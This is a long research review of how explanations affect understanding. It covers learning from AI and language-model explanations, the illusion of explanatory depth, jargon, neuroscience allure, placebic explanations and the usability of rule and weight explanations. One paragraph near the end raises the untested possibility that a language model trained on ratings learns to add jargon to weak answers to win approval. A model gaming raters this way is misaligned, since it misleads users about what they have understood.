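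Explaining can also entrench a false belief. People who explain why a hypothesis might be true tend to become more confident in it, according to research that Williams and Lombrozo cite. In an experiment that Lombrozo describes, cars of a certain colour and size used less fuel. Adults and children attributed this to size and ignored colour. But they were more willing to consider colour as a cause if they had read how it might affect fuel use, for example by changing the driver's mood. A rather weak story changed how people interpreted the same evidence.

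What a learner tries to explain affects how much they learn. Robert Siegler taught children that the number of objects in a row stays the same when someone spreads them out. As Lombrozo notes in *Explanation and Abductive Inference* (2012), children who explained the correct answer improved more than children who explained their own answer, which might have been wrong. Similarly, trying to explain why an AI system's output is right may make a user more confident in it even when it is wrong.

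### Learning from an AI system's explanation

Research on teaching suggests that people learn less from receiving an explanation than from producing one, and someone who reads an AI system's explanation only receives it. Tutors often learn more from a lesson than the students they teach. In the studies that Bisra and colleagues combined, explaining to oneself worked better than an instructor's explanation, which worked better than no explanation (ZME Science, 2018). Lombrozo adds that teachers' explanations are more likely to help if they fit what the learner already knows, appeal to general principles and let the learner ask questions.

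Krzysztof Gajos and Lena Mamykina (2022) tested whether people learn from AI explanations in *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?* Participants made decisions about nutrition with help from a simulated AI system, and the researchers measured whether they had learned anything that improved their later decisions. There were three experiments:

- In the first, participants saw a recommendation and an explanation before they chose. They made better decisions than people without help but did not learn.
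- In the second, they chose first, then saw the recommendation and explanation and could change their answer. Again their decisions improved, but they did not learn.
- In the third, they saw only the explanation and had to work out the decision from it. Their decisions improved and they also learned.

Gajos and Mamykina suggest that participants in the third experiment learned because they had to think about the explanation to use it. The others could simply accept the recommendation. This resembles self-explanation, except that the AI system provides the facts and the person only has to draw the conclusion.

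The symptom checker could likewise tell the woman that tightness during effort can mean the heart isn't getting enough blood, and leave her to decide what to do. She might learn more about her heart, but she might also decide to wait. Withholding the recommendation makes sense in training, or when mistakes do little harm, but not when a user needs urgent advice.

An explanation can also help people learn by addressing a mistake they are likely to make. In Buçinca and colleagues' later experiment with exercise advice, participants always saw the AI's recommendation, but they still learned more from this kind of explanation than from a one-sided one.

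Language models raise the question in a different form because they can do most of a person's work, not just explain it. The title of a 2026 letter in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* sums up the concern: *Producing more while understanding less with large language models*. Recent experiments partly support it.

*The Impact of Large Language Models vs Web Searches on Learning* (Leogrande, 2026) summarises seven studies by Jin Ho Yun and Shiri Melumad with over 10,000 participants. People who learned about a subject from a language model's summaries tended to understand it less deeply than people who used ordinary web searches. In a typical study, participants looked up a practical subject, such as how to plant a vegetable garden, and then wrote advice for a friend. Those who had used a language model wrote shorter advice with fewer facts. Advice is an indirect measure of understanding, because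 someone who understands a subject may still write little about it. But the result fits the research on self-explanation, since people who read several web pages have to put the information together themselves.

Hamsa Bastani and colleagues measured learning more directly in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025). Nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey practised mathematics with one of two versions of GPT-4 or without AI, then took an exam without any help. The first version, which worked like an ordinary chatbot, raised practice scores by 48%, but its users did 17% worse in the exam than students who had practised without AI. The second version gave hints designed by teachers and did not reveal the answers. It raised practice scores by 127% and largely avoided the harm to exam scores, but did not clearly improve them. Current models are much more capable than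 GPT-4. They can probably give better hints, but their answers are also more often correct, which gives students less reason to work problems out themselves.

How people use a model may matter as much for learning as how its designers set it up. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin had 52 software developers complete tasks with a programming library that was new to them. Those with an AI assistant averaged 50% on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67% for those without one, and they were not significantly faster. Developers who handed the work to the assistant generally scored below 40%. Those who asked it conceptual questions, or asked it to explain the code it wrote, averaged 65% or more. The developers chose how to use the assistant, so the better scores may reflect more motivated learners, and only a few people followed each style of use.

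Cruz (2026) argues in *Illusions of Understanding from Outsourcing Thinking to LLMs* that delegating research to language models increases the risk that scientists will believe they understand something when they do not, and that there are no shortcuts to understanding. The experiments support the narrower conclusion that people learn less when a model does the thinking for them. The students who got hints and the developers who asked for explanations did about as well as people without AI.

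The harm may also be limited to the skills that people stop practising. Cash, Kelly and colleagues (2026) think there is good reason to worry that handing tasks to AI could keep people from learning skills or cause them to lose skills they have. They are less convinced that it will weaken basic cognitive abilities. Years of research on cognitive training have found that practice mainly improves performance on the practised task, which suggests that basic abilities are hard to strengthen or weaken.

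## Why can an explanation satisfy readers who have not understood it?

A reader can learn almost nothing from an explanation and still be pleased with it. Suppose the symptom checker showed the woman with the tight chest this message: "You should see a doctor today because your multivariate risk stratification is elevated." This only repeats, in technical terms, that the system rated her case as urgent, and it would not help her work out what advice her brother would get. But she might well rate the explanation highly if researchers asked her to score it.

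Such a rating measures explanatory satisfaction, or how good an explanation feels to a person. Psychologists have studied how this satisfaction can differ from understanding by asking people how well they could explain something themselves, and by asking people to judge explanations that somebody else wrote.

### The illusion of explanatory depth

In 2002, the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people how well they understood everyday things such as zips and can openers. Gaviria and Corredor (2024), in *Understanding, fast and shallow*, describe the procedure:

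1. Participants learned to use a scale from 1 to 7, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding.
2. They rated how well they understood the workings of 48 items.
3. They wrote step-by-step explanations of how four of the items worked.
4. They answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, then read an expert's explanation.
5. They rated their understanding of the items again.

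The later ratings were lower, and Rozenblit and Keil called the initial overestimate the illusion of explanatory depth. In two of their studies, ratings fell by 0.49 standard deviations. If ratings follow a bell curve, the average first rating was higher than about 69% of the later ones.

The illusion was smaller or absent for other kinds of knowledge, including national capitals, film plots and how to cook pasta. Rozenblit and Keil therefore distinguished it from general overconfidence. Later researchers found it in children and in adults' understanding of government policies. Education doesn't reliably prevent it. In one study that Gaviria and Corredor cite, graduates overestimated how well they could explain topics from their own field, but not everyday topics.

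Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, summarise four reasons that Rozenblit and Keil gave for the illusion:

- People overestimate how well they will remember what they have observed.
- People who can name the main parts of a device assume that they also know how those parts work.
- It is hard to tell when an explanation of a mechanism is complete, whereas people can easily check whether they can name a capital.
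- People often recall facts and follow procedures, but they rarely have to explain a complex mechanism.

People may also confuse knowing how to use something with knowing how it works. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* gives the example of someone who asks "How does this work?" while trying to pair a phone with a Bluetooth speaker. That person wants instructions, not an account of short-range radio waves.

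Another proposal is that people count other people's knowledge as their own. Julianne Wilson's *Strength and Persistence of the Illusion of Explanatory Depth* describes research by Steven Sloman and Nathaniel Rabb in which people claimed to understand made-up phenomena better when they read that scientists understood them and that the information was easy to get. If the proposal is right, having a chatbot within reach could make people feel more knowledgeable before they ask it anything.

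Gaviria and Corredor tested whether a full working memory makes people overestimate their understanding more. They analysed data from 255 students who rated their understanding of events in their country's history, some of them under time pressure and while memorising patterns of dots and syllables. The additional load had no direct effect on the illusion. Students who did worse on the memory tasks overestimated their understanding more, but only in an exploratory analysis. Gaviria and Corredor also did not replicate their earlier finding that people overestimate their understanding most on topics they feel they ought to know.

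### Explaining one thing and doubting another

According to the usual account, a person who tries to explain how a zip works discovers gaps in their knowledge of it. Meyers, Gretton and colleagues (2023), in *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, reasoned that if this is right, explaining a zip should not change how people rate their understanding of how snow forms. They recruited 831 people for three experiments, in which participants rated their understanding of six things, tried to explain one, and rated all six again.

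Ratings fell not only for the item participants had explained but also for the other five. This happened even in the third experiment, where the six items came from different fields and included zips, earthquakes and the effect of trade with China on the average American.

In the second and third experiments, a control group copied a description of a room instead of explaining anything. Their ratings also fell, and in the second experiment they fell about half as much as the ratings of people who had explained something.

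These results change what we can conclude when people's ratings of their understanding fall. Some of the drop comes from answering the same question twice. A participant may take the repeated question as a hint that the first answer was exaggerated, or may by then have a stricter idea of what "understanding" means. Explaining something lowers ratings further, but it also lowers them for things the participant did not explain. Meyers and colleagues suggest that failing to explain one thing may make people feel ignorant about others. Alternatively, the illusion may be ordinary overconfidence, which any failure can reduce.

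Julianne Wilson objects that Meyers and colleagues had participants re-rate all six items on one page, which encouraged them to compare the items. In Wilson's own experiment, participants rated twelve devices but explained only six. Ratings again fell for the devices they had not explained, and fell more than for those they had. In a second experiment, some of the effect lasted a week.

Meyers's 2024 thesis, *A Two-Effects Model of Explanation on Exposing the Illusion of Understanding*, combines the specific and general accounts. On this view, failing to explain something shows people the gaps in their knowledge of it and temporarily makes them feel less knowledgeable about most other things. As evidence, Meyers reports that participants lowered their ratings more when their explanations fell further short of what they had claimed to understand, but only for the items they had explained.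 The model less easily explains why participants showed no illusion when the list included common procedures.

Failing to explain something can therefore make people more modest about their understanding without necessarily making them judge it more accurately. Someone who fails to explain how the symptom checker weighs age might also start to doubt things about it that they had understood correctly.

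### Jargon

Readers may also lack the knowledge to tell whether somebody else's explanation is any good. Earlier findings on jargon seemed to conflict. Some psychologists had found that it makes explanations more satisfying, while researchers in science communication had found that it makes them harder to understand.

Cruz and Lombrozo (2025), in *How laypeople evaluate scientific explanations containing jargon*, tried to resolve this with nine experiments and 6,698 participants. They chose topics that most people know little about, such as why some sweets give off light when crushed. The plain version of one explanation was circular: "Because candy is crushed, this can result in visible light". A second version added that "charged leptons collide" and that the light takes the form of electromagnetic waves. A third was as short as the first but replaced plain words with jargon: "Because charged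 leptons collide, visible electromagnetic waves can be released".

Other participants read partial or complete explanations of the same topics. In the complete explanation for the sweets, crushing hard sugar produces static electricity, which discharges energy that is absorbed and then given off as visible light.

Participants rated how satisfying and how comprehensible they found the explanations on scales from 1 to 7. The table shows the average ratings for the plain versions and how much adding jargon changed them. Changes of 0.10 or less were not statistically significant.

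| Explanation | Rating | Plain version | Jargon added | Jargon replacing plain words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circular | Satisfaction | 2.81 | +0.68 | +0.40 |
| Circular | Comprehensibility | 4.25 | −0.10 | −0.48 |
| Partial | Satisfaction | 3.91 | −0.02 | −0.31 |
| Partial | Comprehensibility | 4.82 | −0.60 | −0.94 |
| Complete | Satisfaction | 4.40 | −0.08 | −0.39 |
| Complete | Comprehensibility | 5.23 | −0.55 | −0.83 |

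Replacing plain words with jargon made circular explanations more satisfying to participants, even though they found the jargon versions harder to comprehend. Jargon did not make partial or complete explanations more satisfying, and often made them less so.

Adding jargon made circular explanations more satisfying, but not as satisfying as complete explanations in plain words. The circular explanations with jargon averaged about 3.5 for satisfaction, compared with 4.4 for the complete ones.

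### Why jargon works

Cruz and Lombrozo propose that readers notice the gap in a circular explanation but assume that an unfamiliar term fills it. To test this, they also asked 1,014 participants to what extent each explanation had gaps. Participants saw fewer gaps in circular explanations that contained jargon, and this accounted for a good part of why jargon made those explanations more satisfying. Jargon had much less effect on the gaps they saw in complete explanations.

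Readers might instead have taken jargon as a sign that the writer was an expert. Jargon did make the writer seem more expert, but it also did so in complete explanations, which it did not make more satisfying. The writer's apparent expertise is therefore not enough to explain the result.

Readers did not need to know what the jargon meant. In two further experiments, Cruz and Lombrozo replaced real terms with invented ones, such as "dryholysis" for "hydrolysis" in an explanation of why food waste produces greenhouse gases. The invented words also made circular explanations more satisfying and made them seem to have fewer gaps. The effect remained in the second experiment, which presented the explanations as social media posts to 1,012 people. Each person saw posts either with jargon or without it, so they could not compare the two styles.

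Two more experiments tried to break the illusion:

- In one, 1,026 participants rated an explanation, tried to answer a follow-up question about it and rated it again. Only the complete explanations contained the answer to the question.
- In the other, 512 participants rated circular explanations, wrote their own explanations of the same phenomena and then rated the originals again.

The advantage that jargon gave to circular explanations fell by roughly half both after the follow-up question (0.41 points) and after people wrote their own explanations (0.55 points). Writing an explanation even made people slightly more satisfied with the circular explanations without jargon, perhaps because they found they could not do much better.

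Participants who had read an explanation with jargon also expected others to think more highly of the explanation they were about to write of the same thing. But when Cruz and Lombrozo looked more closely at what 374 participants wrote, only 22% of the explanations written after reading jargon contained any.

Another 421 people then rated the written explanations. Those that kept the jargon scored 0.92 points higher than explanations by people who had read plain versions, while those that dropped it scored no better than the plain-version group's. Before writing, people who would drop the jargon could not predict how others would rate their explanations. After writing, their predictions were weakly related to the ratings.

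People in every group underestimated the quality of their explanations, including these participants, whom Cruz and Lombrozo had expected to overestimate it. The experiment does show that jargon made some people worse at telling which of their explanations were good.

Cruz and Lombrozo also caution against calling it irrational to be satisfied by jargon. A reader may treat an unknown term as a placeholder for something that experts understand, and in some of the experiments jargon made people more inclined to consult an expert. The woman who reads about her "multivariate risk stratification" might sensibly conclude that a doctor would know what it means, but she would be wrong to think that she now knows why she got her advice.

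All these results, including those for comprehensibility, are based on people's judgements, so the experiments did not measure how much people had understood. The nine experiments covered only five topics, and they relied on participants assuming that the jargon was legitimate. Readers who distrust the source might react differently.

Additions other than technical terms can also please readers without informing them. *People's explanatory preferences for scientific phenomena* cites research in which people preferred explanations that were longer, or that named the phenomenon without adding any other information about it.

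### Irrelevant neuroscience

The best-known experiments on this subject concern the brain. In 2008, Deena Skolnick Weisberg and colleagues gave people good and bad explanations of 18 psychological phenomena, with and without irrelevant neuroscience. One phenomenon was the "curse of knowledge", in which people who know a fact overestimate how many others know it. There were four explanations:

| | Without neuroscience | With neuroscience |
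|---|---|---|
| Good | People have trouble taking the point of view of somebody who knows less. | The same, plus a statement that brain scans link the effect to circuits in the frontal lobe. |
| Bad | People make more mistakes when they judge what others know. | The same, plus the statement about brain scans. |

The bad explanation only restates the phenomenon. The statement about frontal lobe circuits adds nothing to either explanation, because it leaves out how those circuits would produce the mistake.

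Weisberg and colleagues tested 81 people with no training in neuroscience, 22 students in a neuroscience class and 48 experts. All three groups preferred good explanations to bad ones. Adding neuroscience to bad explanations made them more satisfying to the untrained people and the students, but not to the experts. The experts found good explanations less satisfying when they contained neuroscience.

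Adding neuroscience to an explanation also makes it longer, and the extra length could have made it more satisfying. Weisberg, Taylor and Hopkins (2015), in *Deconstructing the seductive allure of neuroscience explanations*, separated the two factors in a study with 322 participants and found that each independently made explanations more satisfying.

Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues (2024), in *Replicating the 'seductive allure of neuroscience explanations' effect in a classroom experiment*, repeated the test in two settings. From 2008 to 2022, 887 biology and biochemistry students in Göttingen each rated one explanation of the curse of knowledge on a scale from −2 to 2. They rated the good explanation lower when it included neuroscience from brain scans, with an average of 0.28 compared with 0.83 without it. The bad explanation scored close to zero either way. The averages varied a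 lot from year to year, and the pattern became stable only after about 400 students.

In the other setting, an online study, 430 people rated explanations of all 18 phenomena. Participants ranged from people without a high school diploma to professors of neuroscience. People with less expertise gave explanations higher ratings when they included irrelevant neuroscience, and this effect shrank as expertise increased. Unlike the original study, this one found no clear evidence that irrelevant neuroscience helped bad explanations more than good ones.

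Participants also barely distinguished good explanations from bad. Good explanations received an average rating of 0.89 and bad ones 0.20, although the bad ones explained nothing. Ratings varied about as much between phenomena as between good and bad explanations, so a study that uses only one or two examples could easily reach the wrong conclusion.

A meta-analysis of 60 experiments with 13,800 participants, cited by Väth and colleagues, found that irrelevant neuroscience has a small but reliable effect on people's judgments. The effect was stronger when people rated their satisfaction or understanding than when they gave jury verdicts or judged how convincing something was. Michael and colleagues (2013) combined an earlier study with ten experiments of their own, involving 1,971 people, and found that adding a brain image to a news article had little or no influence on whether readers agreed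 with it.

### From neuroscience to other sciences

Neuroscience might appeal to readers because it explains the mind in terms of something smaller and more basic. If so, chemistry should make explanations of biology more appealing too. Researchers call this effect reductive allure, and a 2016 study by Emily Hopkins and colleagues found it across several sciences.

In *Does Reductive Information Increase Satisfaction With Scientific Explanations?*, Wilson, Lonergan and colleagues (2025) ran three preregistered online experiments with materials and procedures similar, and in some cases identical, to the original ones. They did not find that reductive information made explanations more satisfying. They conclude that the effect may be weaker than researchers had thought, and that it may be changing over time.

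The evidence that irrelevant neuroscience makes explanations more satisfying to non-experts is still fairly good, although the effect is modest and depends on the example. The broader claim that detail from any more basic science has the same effect is now doubtful. Cruz and Lombrozo's finding about jargon in circular explanations is better supported, because they repeated it in several large preregistered experiments.

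The difference may depend on whether the added words look like a mechanism. In Cruz and Lombrozo's explanations, "charged leptons collide" appears where a reader expects one. A stray fact about chemistry might not look like a mechanism, so readers would have less reason to think it completed the explanation. Neither research group tested this idea directly.

### The same gap with AI systems

Users of AI systems also judge explanations without being experts on the system. Chromik and colleagues were among the first to look for the illusion of explanatory depth among these users. Participants played private lenders on an invented platform and saw 16 loan requests, each with an AI system's estimate of the risk that the borrower would miss a payment. Shading showed how much each fact about the borrower contributed to the estimate, measured by its Shapley value.

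The researchers observed 40 people using these explanations and ran the study online with another 107. None of the explanations described the system as a whole, so participants had to work out its general behaviour from single cases. After a test of what they had worked out, participants rated their understanding of the system lower than they had before.

Chromik and colleagues had expected this for two reasons. First, users may turn a few cases into a general rule that other cases contradict. Second, the weights don't show how facts interact, so a fact that counted heavily for one borrower may hardly matter for the next. Users can therefore misunderstand the system even when the explanation of each estimate is correct.

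Technical users may have similar trouble. Chromik and colleagues cite a study in which data scientists and engineers took the output of explanation tools at face value and failed to use it to find problems in the data or the model.

Later work by Meyers and colleagues suggests that some of the drop in ratings in Chromik's study may have come from users rating the same thing twice. A falling rating suggests that users had been too confident, but their test answers are better evidence of what they understood.

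### Explanations with no content

An explanation can also please people when it contains no information. *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (Eiband, Buschek and colleagues, 2019) took this idea from an experiment by Ellen Langer and colleagues, in which a researcher asked people at a library's copying machine to let her go first. When she had only a few pages to copy, 60% agreed if she gave no reason and 94% if she said she was in a rush. If she said she had to make copies, which everyone at the machine had to do, 93% agreed.

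Eiband and colleagues built a mock-up of a nutrition app and had 30 people use it to plan meals for an imaginary mother. Ten received no explanations, and ten received empty ones. One empty explanation said that the app needed the mother's age, weight and height "because the algorithm takes them into account". The other ten were told that the app used these details to calculate figures such as her minimum calorie intake, and were also told how certain each recommendation was. For lunch the app recommended a salad, although the mother disliked salad.

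The table shows how many of the ten people in each group agreed with two statements, and how many chose the salad.

| | No explanation | Empty explanation | Real explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I trust the algorithm and its recommendations" | 2 | 9 | 10 |
| Felt they had understood how the algorithm processed the data | 2 | 8 | 6 |
| Chose the salad | 0 | 4 | 4 |

People who had learned nothing about the algorithm felt that they understood it about as often as people who had received real information. Each group had ten people, all with a background in IT. In groups that small, the difference between eight people and six is meaningless. The difference from the group that received no explanation is larger, but the study is too small to show the size of the effect.

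Eiband and colleagues recommended that researchers compare real explanations with empty ones as well as with no explanation. Otherwise, researchers may credit an explanation's content for an effect that any sentence containing "because" would have had.

Other experiments have found that poor explanations can reduce people's trust in a system. In Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019), *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, participants underestimated the accuracy of an image classifier when its explanations made little sense to them. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, in *My, my, how can I resist you?*, asked people to judge whether songs had won or lost the Eurovision Song Contest, with help from an AI system. A smaller share of those who received plausible but unfaithful explanations followed the AI than of those who received no explanation.

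These results may differ because users can see that something is wrong in some cases but not in others. A person can look at a picture of a dog and see that the system has highlighted the grass. Most people also have opinions about songs, and Spillner and colleagues found that participants tended towards their own intuitive choices. But someone who reads that an algorithm needs her weight has nothing to check the statement against. Satisfaction therefore seems most likely to mislead users when they know least about the subject themselves.

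### Fluent answers from language models

Language models make satisfying explanations very easy to get. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences*, a 2026 essay, argues that this will increase the illusion of depth, because people may mistake a source's shallow explanation for a deep one. Some experiments on learning are consistent with this. In one, people who received exercise advice from an AI system could not tell how much they had learned from it.

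Cruz and Lombrozo found that jargon added nothing to complete explanations, so a model that writes out every step of a mechanism doesn't need it. But developers often train models on people's ratings of their answers. If raters reward technical terms in weak explanations, a model could learn to use those terms in answers that give no mechanism. Cruz and Lombrozo raised this possibility but did not test it.

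In their experiments, jargon lost about half its advantage when raters tried to answer a question using the explanation, or wrote their own version, before scoring it. Developers who asked raters to do either would probably collect ratings closer to what readers had understood. Some of jargon's advantage would remain, which is a reason to record the answers as well as the ratings.

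## Which features of an AI system's explanation make it hard to use?

Because ratings can mislead, some researchers ask people questions they can answer only by using an explanation, then record how long each answer takes and whether it is right. They change one feature of the explanation at a time to find out what slows readers down. They have found that length matters less than the number of steps needed to get from the explanation to the answer.

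### Lines, terms and new concepts

The founding experiments used imaginary aliens so that participants could not rely on what they already knew about food or medicine. *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (Narayanan, Chen and colleagues, 2018) reports a first version with one task. *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019) extends it to three tasks.

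Participants read three observations about an alien and a set of if-then rules that an AI system had supposedly used to recommend it a meal. In a parallel clinical version, the rules linked symptoms to types of drug. The rules stayed on the screen, next to a dictionary that listed, for example, which foods counted as grains. Each question concerned a different alien with different rules, and asked participants to do one of three things:

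- **Simulation:** choose a recommendation that fits the rules.
- **Verification:** check whether a given recommendation fits the rules.
- **Counterfactual:** work out whether the answer to that check would change if one observation were different.

Lage and colleagues recruited 900 people, 150 for each of six experiments. Only 52 to 70 per experiment remained in the analysis, mostly because the others had failed the practice questions. The table shows how each change to the rules affected the time people took to reach a correct answer.

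| Change to the explanation | Clinical version | Recipe version |
|---|---|---|
| One more line | +1.2 s | +1.0 s |
| One more term in each rule's output | +2.4 s | +1.6 s |
| One more new concept | +6.0 s | +5.9 s |
| Concepts left inside the rules instead of defined separately | −13.0 s | −7.9 s |
| Conditions repeated one more time | +1.9 s | +0.9 s |

A new concept therefore added about as much time as five or six additional lines. New concepts, and defining them separately, had statistically reliable effects in both versions. According to the results table, lines and output terms had reliable effects only in the clinical version, but in the paper's text it is the recipe version. Repeating conditions had no reliable effect in either version.

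The effects of adding lines and adding concepts are not quite comparable. Participants could skip a line once they saw that it did not apply to their alien, but Lage and colleagues wrote the rules so that nobody could reach the answer without working through every concept. Each new concept therefore added a step to the reasoning, which a new line mostly did not. If the symptom checker gave the woman with the tight chest a long set of rules, she could quickly skip twenty about children's fevers, but she would have to work through every condition in the rule that covers her.

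None of the changes to the rules reliably affected accuracy, but Lage and colleagues had told participants to put accuracy before speed, so difficult explanations slowed them down instead of causing errors. Accuracy fell sharply in pilot studies with a time limit, which are closer to the situation of a user who spends ten seconds on an explanation.

The type of question also made a large difference. Counterfactual questions took 9 to 21 seconds longer than simulation questions, depending on the experiment, and people generally got fewer of them right. Lage and colleagues think that participants worked out what the system would do in the original case, then did the same for the changed one. People may therefore find an explanation easy to apply to their own case but hard to use for finding out what would change the result.

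### Defining a concept separately

Writers often define a term once so that they can use it again. Suppose the symptom checker's explanation did this:

- "Effort pain" means tightness in the chest on stairs or when carrying something heavy.
- If the user has effort pain and is over 50, the output is "See a doctor today".

It could instead leave the concept inside the rule:

- If the user's chest tightens on stairs or when carrying something heavy, and the user is over 50, the output is "See a doctor today".

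Lage and colleagues expected that defining concepts separately would save time, but participants were 8 to 13 seconds faster when the concepts stayed inside the rules. Narayanan and colleagues had found a hint of this in the earlier version of the study, where participants seemed to prefer one complicated line to several simple ones.

One likely reason is that a separate definition turns one step into two. The reader has to decide whether she has effort pain, remember the result and then find the rule that uses it. Lage and colleagues also suggest that the definitions made the rules harder to scan, and that highlighting might have helped.

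Lage and colleagues call the new concepts "cognitive chunks", after Miller, but a newly introduced term is not yet a chunk in Miller's sense. Forming a chunk takes practice, and the participants in these experiments got none because every alien came with new definitions. Familiar terms may have a different effect. Lage and colleagues cite a 2016 study by Ute Schmid and colleagues in which intermediate concepts that people could recognise sometimes helped them work out a program's behaviour faster.

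Each defined concept also appeared only twice in the rules. A definition might well be worth learning if it replaced a long clause that the reader would otherwise have to reread twenty times, especially for someone who uses the system every day, but the experiments did not test this. They do suggest that an explanation meant to be read once should avoid defining its own terms.

Participants also rated how hard each explanation was to use, and they mostly gave harder ratings to the explanations that took them longer. In the experiments on jargon, by contrast, people were pleased by explanations they found hard to understand. The results may differ because participants here rated each explanation right after trying to answer a question with it. Lage and colleagues suggest that participants may also have liked whatever was fast because they earned more per hour when they finished quickly.

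### Showing more of the model

An explanation can also distract a reader from something she needs to notice. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2021) reports this effect in preregistered experiments in which 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a simple model.

Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment, including its floor area, its number of bathrooms and its distance from the subway. Everyone also saw the same predicted price. Only the presentation of the model differed:

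| | Two facts used | Eight facts used |
|---|---|---|
| Workings visible | The multipliers for bathrooms and floor area | The multipliers for all eight facts |
| Workings hidden | Only the predicted price | Only the predicted price |

In the first experiment, 1,250 people practised on ten apartments and then judged twelve more. For each one, they guessed the model's prediction, saw it, and then estimated the price themselves. As expected, people who saw two multipliers were best at guessing the model's predictions.

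The last two apartments had more bathrooms than bedrooms, and the model priced them much too high. People who could see the model's multipliers corrected these errors less than people who could not. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had not predicted which group would do better, though understanding a model might be expected to help people see where it goes wrong. A second experiment with lower prices, closer to those in the rest of the United States, produced similar results.

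Two further experiments help to explain why. In one, participants estimated each price before they saw the model, and those with visible multipliers corrected its errors better than in the earlier experiments. In the other, visible multipliers again made people worse at correcting the model, but this disadvantage almost disappeared among participants who read a note pointing out the unusual apartments.

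The multipliers therefore seem to have kept people from noticing that the apartments were odd. People could deal with the oddity once somebody pointed it out. Similarly, many of Boger and Franconeri's readers missed an important comparison in a graph with only four bars. In both cases, the information was on the screen and simple enough to understand, but people were looking at something else.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues also found that people who saw all eight multipliers were worse at guessing the model's predictions than any other group, including people who saw none. They had not planned this analysis, so it is weaker evidence than the rest. If it holds up, the simplest account is that people who saw no multipliers relied on their memory of the practice apartments, while people who saw all eight tried a calculation too long to do in their heads.

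### Counting the pieces of a graph

With a multiplier, every additional bathroom adds the same amount to the price, but real relationships are often curved. A generalised additive model (GAM) gives each input its own curve and adds up the results, so it can show, for example, that risk rises slowly with age until 50 and quickly afterwards. A GAM with many inputs gives the reader a page of curves to interpret.

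Abdul, von der Weth and colleagues (2020), in *COGAM*, tried to measure how much work such a page demands. Earlier research on graphs had found that people take longer to comprehend a line that changes direction more often. Abdul and colleagues therefore divide each curve at its peaks and troughs and count the sections, which they call visual chunks. A curve with two turning points has three. They give straight lines and bars weights of their own, so that the total is:

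load = sections of curves + α × straight lines + β × bars

They estimated α and β from how long people took on a reading task that involved memorising the graphs. Suppose the symptom checker's explanation had a curve for age with two turning points (three sections), a curve for hours of sleep with one (two sections), and three bars. If a bar counted half as much as a section of a curve, the load would be 3 + 2 + 1.5 = 6.5. Smoothing away a small dip in the age curve would remove both its turning points and reduce the load to 4.5.

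Smoothing also reduces accuracy, because the dip may be real. The COGAM program therefore looks for simplifications that lower the load while losing as little accuracy as possible. According to NUS Computing's *Human-centred explainable AI*, an article for general readers from the researchers' university, the program gradually straightens each curve, turns curves that have become straight into bars, and drops inputs whose effect has shrunk to zero.

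Abdul and colleagues tested the method in simulations on four datasets and in a study with 398 users. They conclude that it can reduce cognitive load without losing accuracy, or improve accuracy without adding load. *Quantifying Visual Properties of GAM Shape Plots* (Kruschel, Bohlen and colleagues, 2024) builds on the same idea by relating properties such as the number of peaks and troughs to the cognitive load people perceive.

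The method lets a designer see how much accuracy is lost when each section is removed. But it counts features of the drawing and does not account for what the reader already knows. A cardiologist might recognise a familiar curve as one unit, however many times it turns. The count also includes everything on the page, although a reader with a question about age needs only the curve for age. A loss of accuracy that is small on average can still be large for the people in the dip.

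### Rules or weights?

*Rules or Weights?* (Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026) reports that earlier comparisons of rules and weights gave conflicting results. Marco Ribeiro and colleagues found in 2018 that rules helped people predict a system's outputs more precisely and with less effort on some tasks, while Peter Hase and Mohit Bansal found in 2020 that weights helped more.

Rawshan and colleagues compared explanations based on rules with explanations based on weights. They tested 340 participants, after excluding another 300 who failed questions about how to read the explanations. The AI system was a small neural network that sorted either mushrooms or red wines into "Type 1" and "Type 2", using no more than six properties, such as a wine's alcohol and acidity. One group saw rules in the form of a decision tree, a flowchart that compares one property at a time with a cut-off value. Another group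 saw weights, which they could multiply by the properties' values before adding up the results. A third group sometimes saw rules and sometimes saw weights.

The explanations only approximated the network. Rawshan and colleagues chose cases in which the explanations agreed with the network 90% of the time, so someone who applied an explanation perfectly would have scored 90%, compared with about 50% for guessing.

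In forward simulation, participants predicted the network's output for 40 cases and learned the right answer after each one. The explanation was visible in only some of the cases, and in the others they had to work from memory. People in the rules group did much better when they could see the rules:

| Rules group | Rules visible | Rules hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Mushrooms | 78.7% | 63.9% |
| Wine | 74.8% | 63.9% |

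People in the weights group did about equally well either way. To follow a tree from memory, a reader has to recall a property, its cut-off, the branch to take and then the next property, and a single error can lead to the wrong answer. In an earlier think-aloud study of 24 students, one said he had compared a value with 0.56 when the cut-off was 0.72. Forgetting the numbers matters less with weights, because a reader can still remember that high alcohol counts towards Type 2.

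Rawshan and colleagues conclude that people can internalise weights more easily than rules, but the equal scores could also mean that people made little use of the weights even when they saw them. When the explanation was in view, the weights group scored only 65.6% on mushrooms, against 78.7% for the rules group. The experiment had no group without explanations, so it cannot show how much people learned just from seeing the right answers.

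Neither rules nor weights were better overall. For wine, people who learned from weights scored 72.3% from memory, compared with 63.9% for those who learned from rules. Rawshan and colleagues attribute the difference partly to the data. The properties of wine affect the output fairly evenly, which weights can describe, while the mushrooms follow more irregular patterns that suit a decision tree. A designer choosing between rules and weights should therefore look first at how the system behaves.

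### Changing the output

After the prediction task, participants did 40 counterfactual trials, in which they had to change one property as little as possible so that the network would give the opposite output. They received no feedback this time. For wine, participants with weights succeeded 43.6% of the time and those with rules 26.8%. For mushrooms, the groups did not differ significantly.

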